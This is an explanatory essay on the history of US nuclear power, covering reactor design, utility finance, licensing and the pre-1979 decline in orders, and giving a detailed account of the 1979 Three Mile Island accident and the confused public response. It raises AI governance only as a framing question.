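# Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the slowdown of nuclear power: why two accidents produced restraint, and whether AI is a similar case

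## How reactors were built, paid for and licensed

Nuclear power is electricity generated from the heat of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Power companies began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, and for some years nuclear power seemed likely to displace coal. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident and its background, reports that in early 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the industry, expected the country to have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. The United States now has about 95, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress.

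On 28 March 1979, cooling failed at the second unit of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and part of its core melted, though little radiation escaped. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In the following decades, many countries built few reactors or none, and some closed working reactors. People who debate how to govern artificial intelligence now look back at this history because societies seem to have held back a powerful technology after it went wrong.

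Judging whether AI is a similar case requires distinguishing a slowdown from restraint, retreat and safety reform. A slowdown is a fall in the rate of building, whatever the cause; utilities may stop ordering because demand is flat or borrowing is expensive. Technological restraint means building or using less of a technology than its backers could and otherwise would have, because of concern about its harms. Retreat is the strong form of restraint, and includes cancelled projects, closures and bans on new building. Safety reform changes rules, equipment or training while building continues, so it is not retreat. US reactor orders fell after 1973, before either accident, so the accidents cannot explain the whole slowdown.

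Disasters more often lead to reform than to retreat. Airlines have kept flying after crashes, under stricter rules, and military reactor programmes continued after accidents of their own. Accidents at civil power reactors led to retreat partly because of the physics of the reactors, and in good part because of how Americans had financed and licensed them well before 1979.

### Heat that outlasts the chain reaction

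Walker compares a power reactor to a teakettle because it heats water to make steam. The steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. The heat comes from the core, which is made of uranium pellets stacked in metal tubes (the cladding). When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Operators hold this chain reaction steady with control rods made of boron, cadmium or a similar material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods in quickly, which engineers call a trip or a scram, stops the chain reaction.

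Shutting down a reactor does not stop all of its heat. Fission leaves behind lighter radioactive atoms, called fission products, which keep decaying and warming the fuel whatever the operators do. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives typical figures for this decay heat of about 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day, with a much slower decline after that. Three Mile Island's second unit, TMI-2, could generate about 900 megawatts of electricity, which takes roughly three times as much heat. After a shutdown from full power, its core would give off about 190 megawatts of heat at first and nearly 30 a day later.

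Water therefore has to keep flowing through the core long after a reactor has shut down. If the flow fails, the fuel can overheat until the cladding breaks and the pellets melt, which is called a core meltdown. The danger to the public comes from the fission products that can then escape from the fuel. Several safeguards limit their release. The fuel and cladding retain part of the material, and a steel pressure vessel three to ten inches thick surrounds the core. Emergency cooling systems can flood the core if the normal supply fails. A containment building of steel and concrete, which may be twenty storeys tall, encloses all of it.

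Early designers trusted the containment building to hold even if everything inside it failed, but larger reactors undermined that trust. In 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen, a safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that a meltdown was very unlikely but that molten fuel might breach the building if the emergency cooling did not work. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", joking that the fuel would head for China. From then on the public's protection depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at scale. When researchers in Idaho tested a small version in 1970 and 1971, on an electrically heated core nine inches long, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the core. Walker notes that the rig differed from a real reactor in more than size. The tests cast doubt on the calculations used to show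 that real systems would work, though they did not prove that those systems would fail. By then utilities had dozens of large reactors on order.

### From submarines to power companies

The industry had got so far ahead of its own test results partly because of its military origins. The first large reactors made plutonium for bombs during the Second World War, and the next important ones powered submarines. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology, with weapons as the priority. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, opened in 1957 with a reactor adapted from naval work. Most American power reactors since then have used ordinary water to cool the core, as the Navy's did.

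Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the decision mainly to the Cold War, with electricity shortages playing little part. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race", and they wanted a peaceful use of atomic energy to set beside the hydrogen bomb. The new Act left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting civil reactors and protecting the public from them. Private utilities were lukewarm because coal and oil were cheap. The AEC offered them research, subsidies and a seven-year waiver of charges for using government-owned fuel, but it wanted private firms to put up the capital for the plants. Some Democrats in Congress thought this too slow, and in 1956 their bill to have the AEC itself build six pilot plants was narrowly defeated.

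Private utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers only after manufacturers took on the risk of cost overruns. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility the complete 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar "turnkey" offers, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, and 68 between 1966 and 1968. An order is a contract to buy a reactor, usually signed many years before the plant produces any power. Manufacturers were also selling designs of up to 1,100 megawatts when the largest reactors with any operating record produced 200 or less. Once the fixed-price offers ended, utilities that ordered these large, unproven designs bore most of the risk of cost overruns.

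### Money spent before the first sale

That risk mattered more for a reactor than for other power stations because more of the money has to be spent before there is any electricity to sell. A gas-fired plant is fairly cheap to build, but fuel can make up 70 percent of the cost of its electricity. With a reactor, construction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of the power, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). MIT Technology Review's *One secret to building affordable nuclear*, drawing on a report from the MIT Energy Initiative, puts the possible share above 80 percent. Uranium is a small part of the cost, so stopping a finished reactor saves very little and its owner will want to run it day and night. If the reactor is only half built, the owner has already spent a large sum and has no electricity to sell.

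The reactor accounts for a small part of the cost of building a nuclear plant. In a 1980 US Department of Energy breakdown for a hypothetical 1,100-megawatt plant, excluding finance, the reactor equipment, turbine equipment and buildings each made up between 15 and 20 percent of the cost. About a third went on indirect costs such as engineering, site management and administration, and the engineering design alone cost nearly as much as the reactor. Decay heat accounts for some of the expense, because the cooling systems must keep working even after serious damage to the plant, which makes them costly to design and install.

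A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if it could be built at once, without interest. Interest during construction is the cost of the money tied up in the plant before it earns anything. Overnight cost depends on concrete, pipes, wages and drawings, while interest depends on rates and time, so a year's delay makes a plant more expensive even if no work is done. For the third and fourth reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, the most recent large American project, the Institute for Progress put the overnight cost at around $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity and expected financing to nearly double it. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the final bill was about $35 billion, or some $15,700 per kilowatt.

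### Who carried the cost

In the United States, most of this money came from investor-owned utilities, which were private power companies with shareholders and bondholders. One of them, General Public Utilities, owned Three Mile Island through its subsidiaries. The main owner and operator among these was Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), which served about 350,000 customers in Pennsylvania. An investor-owned utility usually had a local monopoly, and in exchange a state commission set its prices. The commission allowed it to recover its running costs and earn a return on its rate base, the value of the plant that the commission accepted as serving customers.

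A utility's return on a reactor depended on getting the cost into the rate base. The Congressional Budget Office's *Financial Condition of the U.S. Electric Utility Industry* (1986) describes the usual practice. While a plant was under construction, the utility often kept its costs in a separate account, where they did not affect the price of electricity. When the plant went into service, the utility asked the commission to add the accumulated sum, with a return on it, to the rate base. The commission then held a prudence review, which examined whether the company had spent the money prudently and whether customers needed the plant. It could refuse some or all of the cost on either ground, and shareholders would bear what it refused.

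Many commissions let utilities pass higher fuel bills on to customers quickly through automatic clauses. Utilities could therefore recover the main cost of a gas plant soon after paying it, while recovering the main cost of a reactor, its construction, took much longer and required a hearing. This difference hardly mattered in the 1960s, because demand was growing at about 7 percent a year and there would soon be customers for a new plant's power. It still influenced what utilities did. Met Ed declared TMI-2 to be in commercial operation on 30 December 1978, three months before the accident and in time to secure certain rate and tax benefits for that year. The declaration was an essential step towards adding the plant to the rate base and had no connection with the federal safety review.

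A state-owned utility worked differently. The French state had owned Électricité de France since 1946, so the company could borrow on the state's credit, and the government that approved its reactors also had the final say on its prices. Delays still cost the company money, but taxpayers or customers at large bore the loss, and the decision to continue or give up belonged to a government that had wanted the reactors in the first place. In America, a company could run out of lenders even when the government wanted its reactors just as much.

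### Two licences

Under the 1954 Act, a US utility also had to apply for two federal approvals, first a construction permit and then, once the plant was complete, an operating licence. The AEC granted both until Congress broke it up and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in January 1975. At each stage, the agency's staff and an independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each reviewed the design. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that the law requires a public hearing before a construction permit is granted. Before an operating licence is granted, people whose interests are at stake may request a hearing. Outsiders can join these hearings as full parties, known as interveners.

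The AEC licensed reactors in two steps because, as it openly admitted, nobody in the 1950s could settle every safety question in advance for a machine that had not been built yet, and it did not want to wait. At the first stage it asked only for "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, and left the remaining questions for later. In 1956, for example, a group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee told the AEC that it did not know enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit anyway, labelling it "conditional".

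Two-step licensing let construction start early, but the utility spent nearly all the money before it had permission to operate the plant. During construction, regulators could require changes in response to new information (a backfit), and at the second stage opponents could ask for another hearing. TMI-2 was licensed with little difficulty. No intervener opposed the construction permit, which the AEC issued in December 1969. When Met Ed applied for the operating licence in 1974, two local groups objected, arguing among other things that the evacuation plans were unworkable. The licensing board accepted the NRC staff's reply that people in the path of a radioactive plume could move five miles away in three to six hours. The NRC issued the licence in February 1978, more than eight years after the permit. The plant cost about $700 million. Every reactor of the boom years went through the two-step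 process, though since 1989 utilities have been able to apply for a single combined licence instead.

### The cap on liability

Congress dealt with the risk of accident liability at the outset. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry but plainly too little for the worst case. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that without government help on insurance his company would stop work on the Dresden plant, then under construction in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million of federal cover and capped the industry's liability for any one accident at the combined $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 money by the NRC's estimate. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure, rather arbitrarily according to Walker and Wellock, to avoid promising the industry unlimited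 cover. It was not based on any estimate of damage.

Congress has since moved most of the burden to the industry. Under 1975 amendments, the owners of all large reactors must contribute if an accident at one plant exhausts that plant's insurance. By early 2025, the plant's insurance and these contributions together came to about $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about damages above that. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares companies the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that it assures victims a source of money, perhaps sooner than the ordinary courts would.

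The Price-Anderson Act removed only part of the nuclear industry's commercial exposure, which matters for explaining the industry's retreat. Commercial exposure here means dependence on private investors, customers, insurers and courts, any of which can make a project fail. The Act capped what courts could take from a reactor's owner for harm to the public, and it made insurance for such harm available where the market had offered too little. It did not protect shareholders whose reactor was wrecked, late or unwanted. Claims from Three Mile Island, the largest in the Act's history, came to about $71 million, at most about a tenth of what TMI-2 had cost to build.

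## The decline that began before 1979

US utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, but only four in 1975. Many later accounts nevertheless date the industry's decline from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In *Was the Three Mile Island Accident in 1979 the Main Cause ...?*, the energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011) checked those accounts against reactor records. They combined their own database of US reactors with two lists of cancellations, preferring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list where the two disagreed, and counted how many projects received a construction permit, were completed, were cancelled or shut down permanently each year. About 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

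Official statistics give nearly the same result. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 259 orders and 124 cancellations from 1953 to 2003. Of those cancellations, 53 (43 percent) came before 1979.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
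| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Utilities placed 108 reactor orders from 1972 to 1974, 13 from 1975 to 1978, and none from 1979 to 2003.

The 40 percent figure counts a contract for a reactor the same as a half-finished building. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), which uses a slightly different count, shows how far each project had got. Of the 52 reactors that utilities cancelled by the end of 1978, only six had a construction permit or a limited authorisation to start work, and construction had not begun on any of them. Between 1980 and 1982 utilities cancelled another 40, of which 18 were already under construction. Before the accident, then, utilities were mostly cancelling planned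 reactors, which cost them far less than abandoning reactors they had started to build.

Some observers had already concluded that the boom was over. In 1978 Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published a history of the industry called *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*. Federal officials were more hopeful. A 1979 report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, included a scenario based on the government's expectations before the accident, in which nuclear capacity rose steadily to 340 gigawatts by 2000. U.S. capacity was about 50 gigawatts in 1979 and reached only 98 by 2000. The government expected much less growth than the AEC had when it forecast 1,000 reactors, but it still expected utilities to start ordering again.

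### Slower growth in demand

In a 1983 study, the Energy Information Administration examined why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors since 1972. It used state commission rulings for the costliest cases and asked the companies about the rest. Most cancellations had more than one reason. Lower demand forecasts were cited in 52 cases, trouble raising money in 44, and changing or uncertain regulation in 38. In 18 cases another source of power looked cheaper, and in six a state had refused approval. Utilities gave broadly the same reasons before the accident as after it, though they mentioned cheaper alternatives more often towards the end of the eleven years. They had an incentive to blame events outside their control, because they wanted state commissions to let them recover the money they had spent, but industry-wide figures support much of what they said.

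Utilities had counted on electricity demand growing 7 percent a year, which it did until the early 1970s. By the late 1970s the rate was around 3 percent. A utility needed about ten years to plan and build a reactor. Over that time, demand of 5,000 megawatts would grow to about 9,800 at 7 percent a year, but only to about 6,700 at 3 percent, a difference of roughly the output of three large reactors.

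The price of electricity was part of the reason for the change. Lanouette (1985), in a history of the American nuclear programme, points out that electricity had been getting cheaper for four decades, which had encouraged people to use more. Planners assumed that demand would keep growing whatever the price. In the early 1970s inflation pushed costs up, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised the price of fuel and helped bring on a recession.

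Utilities were slow to accept that electricity demand was no longer growing as fast as it had. In 1973 regional planners expected peak demand to grow by 6 to 10 percent a year. Their 1977 forecasts still ranged from about 3 to 6 percent, and they kept lowering them into the 1980s. This lag helps explain why utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974, after the embargo had begun, and then spent years cancelling orders a few at a time.

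Meanwhile, plants from the earlier boom kept opening. A utility's reserve margin is the capacity it has beyond its customers' highest demand, as a percentage of that demand. Utilities usually aimed for 15 to 20 percent, enough to cover breakdowns, and the industry stayed within that range from 1966 to 1973. Koomey and Hultman calculate that the margin then jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and remained between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. These are national averages, and some regions may have had little spare capacity, but a typical utility in the late 1970s had no pressing need for another large power station of any kind.

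Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, argued in January 1980 that slow growth in demand had undermined the case for building reactors. Later that year, GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* listed five main reasons why utilities were cancelling or postponing power stations of all types, with falling growth in demand first and doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power fourth.

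Slower growth in demand did not always justify cancelling a reactor. Some utilities burned a lot of oil or gas, and a new reactor could save them so much on fuel that it was worth finishing even if demand stayed flat. Others could postpone a plant and wait for demand to catch up. A company's finances determined whether it could do either.

### Dearer money and weaker companies

Utilities with good credit paid an average of 4.7 percent on new bonds in 1965, 9.2 percent in 1970 and 10.3 percent in 1975. A dollar borrowed for ten years grows to a debt of about $1.58 at the 1965 rate and about $2.67 at the 1975 rate. Higher rates raised the cost of reactors most, because they were expensive and took a long time to build.

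Interest rates alone do not explain the timing of the collapse, however. Most of this rise had happened by 1970, and utilities placed their largest orders in 1972 and 1973. Koomey and Hultman emphasize the peak in US interest rates, which reached around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. That peak may help explain why orders did not return after the accident, but it came too late to have stopped them in 1975.

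The utilities that had to pay the interest had also become financially weaker. Fuel prices rose sharply after 1973, and state commissions were slow to let utilities raise their prices to match, partly under pressure from consumer groups to keep bills down. Moody's, the bond-rating agency, rated 89 percent of a sample of utilities above Baa in 1965, but only half in 1975. A rating of Baa or lower effectively stopped many large investors from buying a company's bonds. Share prices also fell, from an average of 2.3 times the book value of the assets behind them in 1965 to 0.8 times in 1975. Issuing new shares at that price reduced what existing shareholders owned, so managers had good reason to avoid unnecessary investment.

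Cancelling a reactor relieved the strain quickly by ending the spending and, where the commission agreed, allowing the company to start recovering what it had already spent. Publicly owned utilities could raise their prices more freely and were under less of this pressure. Investor-owned utilities had ordered 88 of the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, but produced about three-quarters of the country's electricity. This is consistent with commercial exposure having mattered, though the difference is not large. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority could borrow easily, but it still cancelled four reactors in 1982 because it no longer expected to need them.

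### Building before the design was ready

The reactors were also proving harder to build than their buyers had expected. Many utilities chose large, untried models and started construction with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Engineers finished the drawings while crews were at work, and a late change to one system could mean tearing out another. The country's first 21 commercial nuclear plants, completed by 1971, cost roughly twice their estimates, according to Lanouette.

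Costs kept climbing. In its review of 1973, the AEC blamed slow licensing and new safety and environmental standards, but also late equipment deliveries, a shortage of skilled workers, falling productivity on site and general inflation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* reproduces the list. Several of these causes had nothing to do with regulators, and some also affected coal plants.

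Construction times are harder to interpret. Reactors begun in the 1960s took about six years to build on average, and those begun in the 1970s took twelve. But many of the later group were still unfinished in 1979, so their average includes any delay the accident caused. Koomey and Hultman looked at the quickest project begun in each year. Those begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years, and those begun in 1973 and 1974 took noticeably longer. Koomey and Hultman think these later plants may have been too far along to change easily when new rules arrived after the accident. The doubling of costs by 1971 is therefore better evidence of early trouble than the twelve-year average.

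Running a finished reactor was still attractive. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* cites an industry report for 1974 in which nuclear plants cost less to operate and maintain than coal plants with equipment to remove sulphur. High oil prices had also nearly ended construction of oil-fired plants. The embargo therefore gave utilities a reason to want nuclear electricity while making new reactors harder to pay for.

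### Regulation before any famous accident

Regulators were struggling with the boom well before 1979. Between 1965 and 1970, according to Walker and Wellock's history for the NRC, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 percent. The average time to process a construction permit application rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Reviews slowed because there were more applications and because open questions about emergency cooling in larger reactors made them harder to assess.

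In July 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC was neglecting the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. From then on the AEC had to examine the environmental effects of each proposed reactor itself and compare the reactor with the alternatives. The agency issued ten construction permits in 1970, four in 1971 and eight in 1972.

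Utilities ordered more reactors in the two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling than in any other two-year period, and by 1974 the AEC was issuing 23 construction permits a year. If stricter licensing discouraged orders, it did so gradually, as companies learned what it would cost them.

Technical requirements also multiplied. The agency's regulatory guides, which describe methods it will accept for meeting its rules, rose in number from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Each guide could lead to expensive modifications at plants under construction, though the count doesn't measure those costs. The Energy Information Administration traces many of the new requirements to faults discovered as larger reactors entered service. To that extent, the cost of regulation was a result of scaling up too fast. Utilities never gave regulation as the only reason for cancelling a plant, but it could cause enough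 delay or expense for other reasons to become decisive.

### Opposition without an accident

Public opposition also began before Three Mile Island, and even before the boom in reactor orders. In 1963 and 1964, local people fought a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, on the California coast near the San Andreas fault, while New Yorkers objected to one at Ravenswood, in the middle of their city. Walker and Wellock give the protesters much of the credit for stopping both. They connect the protests to the earlier debate about fallout from weapons tests, which had made people more afraid of radiation. The victories were local, and utilities went on to order record numbers of reactors elsewhere.

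Opponents became better organised in the 1970s. In February 1975 thousands of people, including many local farmers and winegrowers, occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. A court stopped the work within weeks. Later rulings were mixed, but the owners never built the plant. Wyhl became a model for protesters elsewhere.

California went further in 1976 and adopted a moratorium. Its legislature barred new reactors from receiving a site certificate until the problems of reprocessing and disposing of used fuel had been solved and a state commission had studied whether to build reactors underground. States had no power to regulate radiation safety, which federal law reserved to the NRC. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, explains that the legislators avoided this obstacle by presenting the law as an economic measure, arguing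 that storing used fuel indefinitely might be very expensive. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983.

Benson doubts that the moratorium made much difference, because utilities across the country had nearly stopped ordering reactors anyway. That seems right for the national total. But San Diego Gas & Electric lobbied hard for an exemption for its two planned Sundesert reactors, and cancelled them in 1978 without getting one. This case counts as restraint because the company still wanted to build and a law blocked it. Most of the other early cancellations look more like companies responding to the market.

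The clearest retreat before 1979 took place in Austria. In November 1978, the government held a referendum on whether to open the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. About 50.5 percent voted against, and the plant never operated. No serious accident had prompted the vote. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied his own standing to the result, so some people may have voted against him more than against the reactor. Austria also had no other nuclear power stations, which made the decision easier than it would have been for a country that already depended on them.

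American public opinion had not shifted in the same way. Just before Three Mile Island, 53 percent of respondents in one poll approved of building more nuclear plants and 29 percent opposed it. Opponents could delay projects and sometimes stop them, but they did not yet have majority support.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

The United States had also had a serious reactor accident four years earlier. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the sealant around some electric cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables, disabling one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators kept the core covered with water by other means, so the fuel did not melt, and there was no dangerous release of radiation.

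Koomey and Hultman include the fire among the events that weakened trust in the industry, but a large effect is hard to find in the figures. Utilities cancelled only one reactor in 1976, after 13 in 1975, and a poll four years after the fire found a majority in favour of new plants. The NRC responded with stricter fire protection rules, which were a safety reform rather than a retreat from nuclear power.

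Several circumstances probably limited the damage the fire did to the industry. It was out within a day, nobody had to leave home, and most people heard about it only after the danger had passed. Television paid little attention to nuclear power at the time. Lanouette cites a Media Institute study showing that the networks gave it a quarter of one percent of their evening news in the decade before Three Mile Island. Ownership may also have mattered, because Browns Ferry belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which had no shareholders and set its own prices. The repair bill therefore did not threaten to bankrupt a private company. The damage to the industry seems to have depended less on how close a reactor came to disaster than on what the public saw and who had to pay.

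### The reactors already on order

Koomey and Hultman conclude that demand, interest rates and the industry's other troubles together did more than the accident to prevent new orders after 1979. They also cite a 1978 act that opened the way for independent companies to sell power to utilities, which could then add supply without building large plants themselves. Independent producers began to expand only after 1979, so their growth can help explain why orders did not recover, but not the earlier collapse. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident itself halted the growth of the American fleet. The collapse in orders after 1974 counts against the strongest version of their claim, but without the accident some utilities might still have ordered again once demand had caught up.

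New orders were only part of the industry's business in 1979. The yearbook figures imply that at the end of 1978 utilities had about 125 reactors that they had ordered but neither cancelled nor brought into full operation. By 2003, 51 of these had received full operating licences, three stood unfinished with construction suspended, and utilities had cancelled the other 71. A lack of new orders cannot explain why more than half of these reactors, many of which utilities had begun to build, never produced any electricity.

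## Three Mile Island and the public and official response, 1979 to 1982

The accident at Three Mile Island began at four in the morning on Wednesday 28 March 1979. The reactor, TMI-2, was running at 97 percent of full power, with six people on shift. It was a pressurised water reactor, which has two loops of water. Water in the primary loop flows through the core at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, under such high pressure that it does not boil. In the steam generators it heats the water in the secondary loop, which boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The trouble started in the secondary loop and was not especially alarming at first.

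### From a blocked filter to a meltdown

Workers had spent several hours trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that removes impurities from the secondary loop. Pumps there shut down, for reasons nobody ever established, and a second later the main feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators, stopped too. Backup pumps started automatically, but someone had left two valves closed by mistake, which blocked the water. Heat and pressure built up in the primary loop. After three seconds a relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure, and after eight seconds the control rods entered the core and stopped the chain reaction.

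That left only the decay heat, which the emergency systems could have handled. But the relief valve stuck open when it should have closed after about ten seconds, and cooling water escaped through it. Walker considers this the main mechanical cause of the crisis.

The operators did not know the valve was open. A light on the control panel showed only whether current was flowing to open it. The light was off, so they assumed the valve had closed. More than a hundred other lights were flashing. A gauge on the tank that collected the escaping water might have revealed the leak, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels and nobody checked it.

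About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, enough to make up for the loss. No instrument measured the water in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the primary loop. Water was passing through this tank to the open valve, so the level rose even while the core was losing water. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Four and a half minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut the other back sharply.

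A little over an hour into the accident, the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because steam was mixing with the water. The operators switched off two of them at 5.14 and the other two at 5.41 to prevent damage. The water level then fell below the top of the fuel. At 6.22 a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected that the relief valve was open and had a backup valve closed. By then the primary loop had lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water. The operators restarted one of the large pumps shortly before eight that evening.

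About half of the core had melted, though engineers didn't arrive at this estimate until around 1988. Debris from the reactor had given them strong evidence in 1985 that at least some fuel had melted. The steel pressure vessel survived, partly because the first molten fuel to reach the bottom cooled into a protective crust. The containment building also held, but some radioactive gas escaped because pipes carried contaminated water into a neighbouring building, where the equipment leaked.

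The operators could have prevented serious damage by closing the valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone or keeping the large pumps running. They were not unusually careless or unqualified. Those on duty had trained in the Navy's nuclear programme, and operators at the plant scored above the national average in licensing exams. But the exams were not demanding. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, the pass mark was 70 percent, and training concentrated on routine tasks and minor faults.

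The industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators turned off emergency pumps there too. The reactor was at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 22 minutes an operator noticed the open valve and stopped the leak. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, drafted a warning for the owners of similar plants, but the company never sent it.

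### Doses and health

The release exposed people to very little radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirems, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. The highest dose to anyone at the site boundary would have been less than 100 millirems, below the legal limit of 500 a year for members of the public.

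The core contained about 64 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, a fission product that collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer. Fewer than 20 curies escaped, far less than experts had expected from a meltdown. Most of the remaining iodine dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces inside the plant. Up to 13 million curies of noble gases also escaped, but these do not bond with body tissue.

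In May 1979 a team from three federal agencies projected about one additional cancer death among everyone living within fifty miles. Most later research supports an estimate of about that size. In 1990 a group led by Maureen Hatch of Columbia University found no convincing evidence that the release had affected cancer rates. Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data in 1997 and concluded that lung cancer and leukaemia had increased, and that the release must have been larger than reported. But a University of Pittsburgh team found almost no difference between observed and expected cancer deaths up to 1998 among 32,135 people from within five miles of the plant. The doses are not exact because there were few instruments in the first hours, but a large effect would probably have shown up by 1998.

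The presidential inquiry into the accident concluded that its main effect on health was mental distress.

### Five days of uncertainty

People around the plant had good reason to be distressed, because those in charge kept contradicting one another. Met Ed, which ran the plant, first announced a malfunction that would shut the plant for about a week. Later that morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters everything was under control. An engineer from the state's radiation protection bureau then told them radiation had reached a nearby town, while the company was still denying any release beyond the site. The engineer was wrong, but the state soon measured slightly raised radiation levels as far away as Harrisburg. By the afternoon Scranton was publicly complaining that the company had given conflicting information. The NRC announced there was no sign of a release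 beyond the site at about the time instruments detected one.

The worst confusion came on Friday, when operators vented gas to relieve pressure. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the exhaust stack, and the company measured 14 at the site boundary. At the NRC's response centre near Washington, an official working from a mistaken account of the company's plans had just estimated that venting might cause 1,200 millirems an hour on the ground at the north gate. When someone telephoned to ask about a reading of 1,200, senior staff assumed it had been taken on the ground and advised Pennsylvania to evacuate people downwind, without checking with their own inspectors at the plant.

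Governor Richard Thornburgh would not order an evacuation on the advice of an NRC official he had never heard of. He telephoned the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who could not explain the advice. Shortly before the call, Hendrie had compared himself and Thornburgh to "blind men staggering around". Around midday, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 3,500 of them did, but so did many other people, who had little reason to feel safe staying once officials had said that some of their neighbours should go. In all, about 144,000 people living within fifteen miles left at some point during the crisis.

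Over the weekend the NRC worried that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. Its experts eventually worked out that it could not, because the bubble contained no free oxygen. President Carter visited the plant on Sunday, and Thornburgh withdrew his advice on 9 April. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky later said that what shook the public most was the sight of "men in white coats standing around and scratching their heads".

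The film *The China Syndrome* had prepared people to expect a worse accident. It opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near-accident at a Californian reactor, and Jack Lemmon plays an engineer whose employer ignores his warnings. One character says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. The film was a success before the accident, and it gave journalists a ready comparison. Nobody can say how much it added to the alarm, because there is no way to observe how the public would have reacted without it.

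Earlier assurances made matters worse for the industry. A government study directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT had compared the danger from reactors with other hazards, including meteorites, and found it very small. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, notes that most Americans still believed such reassurances before the accident. Supporters of nuclear power had never claimed that a serious accident was impossible, but few people were likely to remember this. Local residents interviewed that summer stressed that they could see a flood coming but not radiation, and several said they had thought of Hiroshima.

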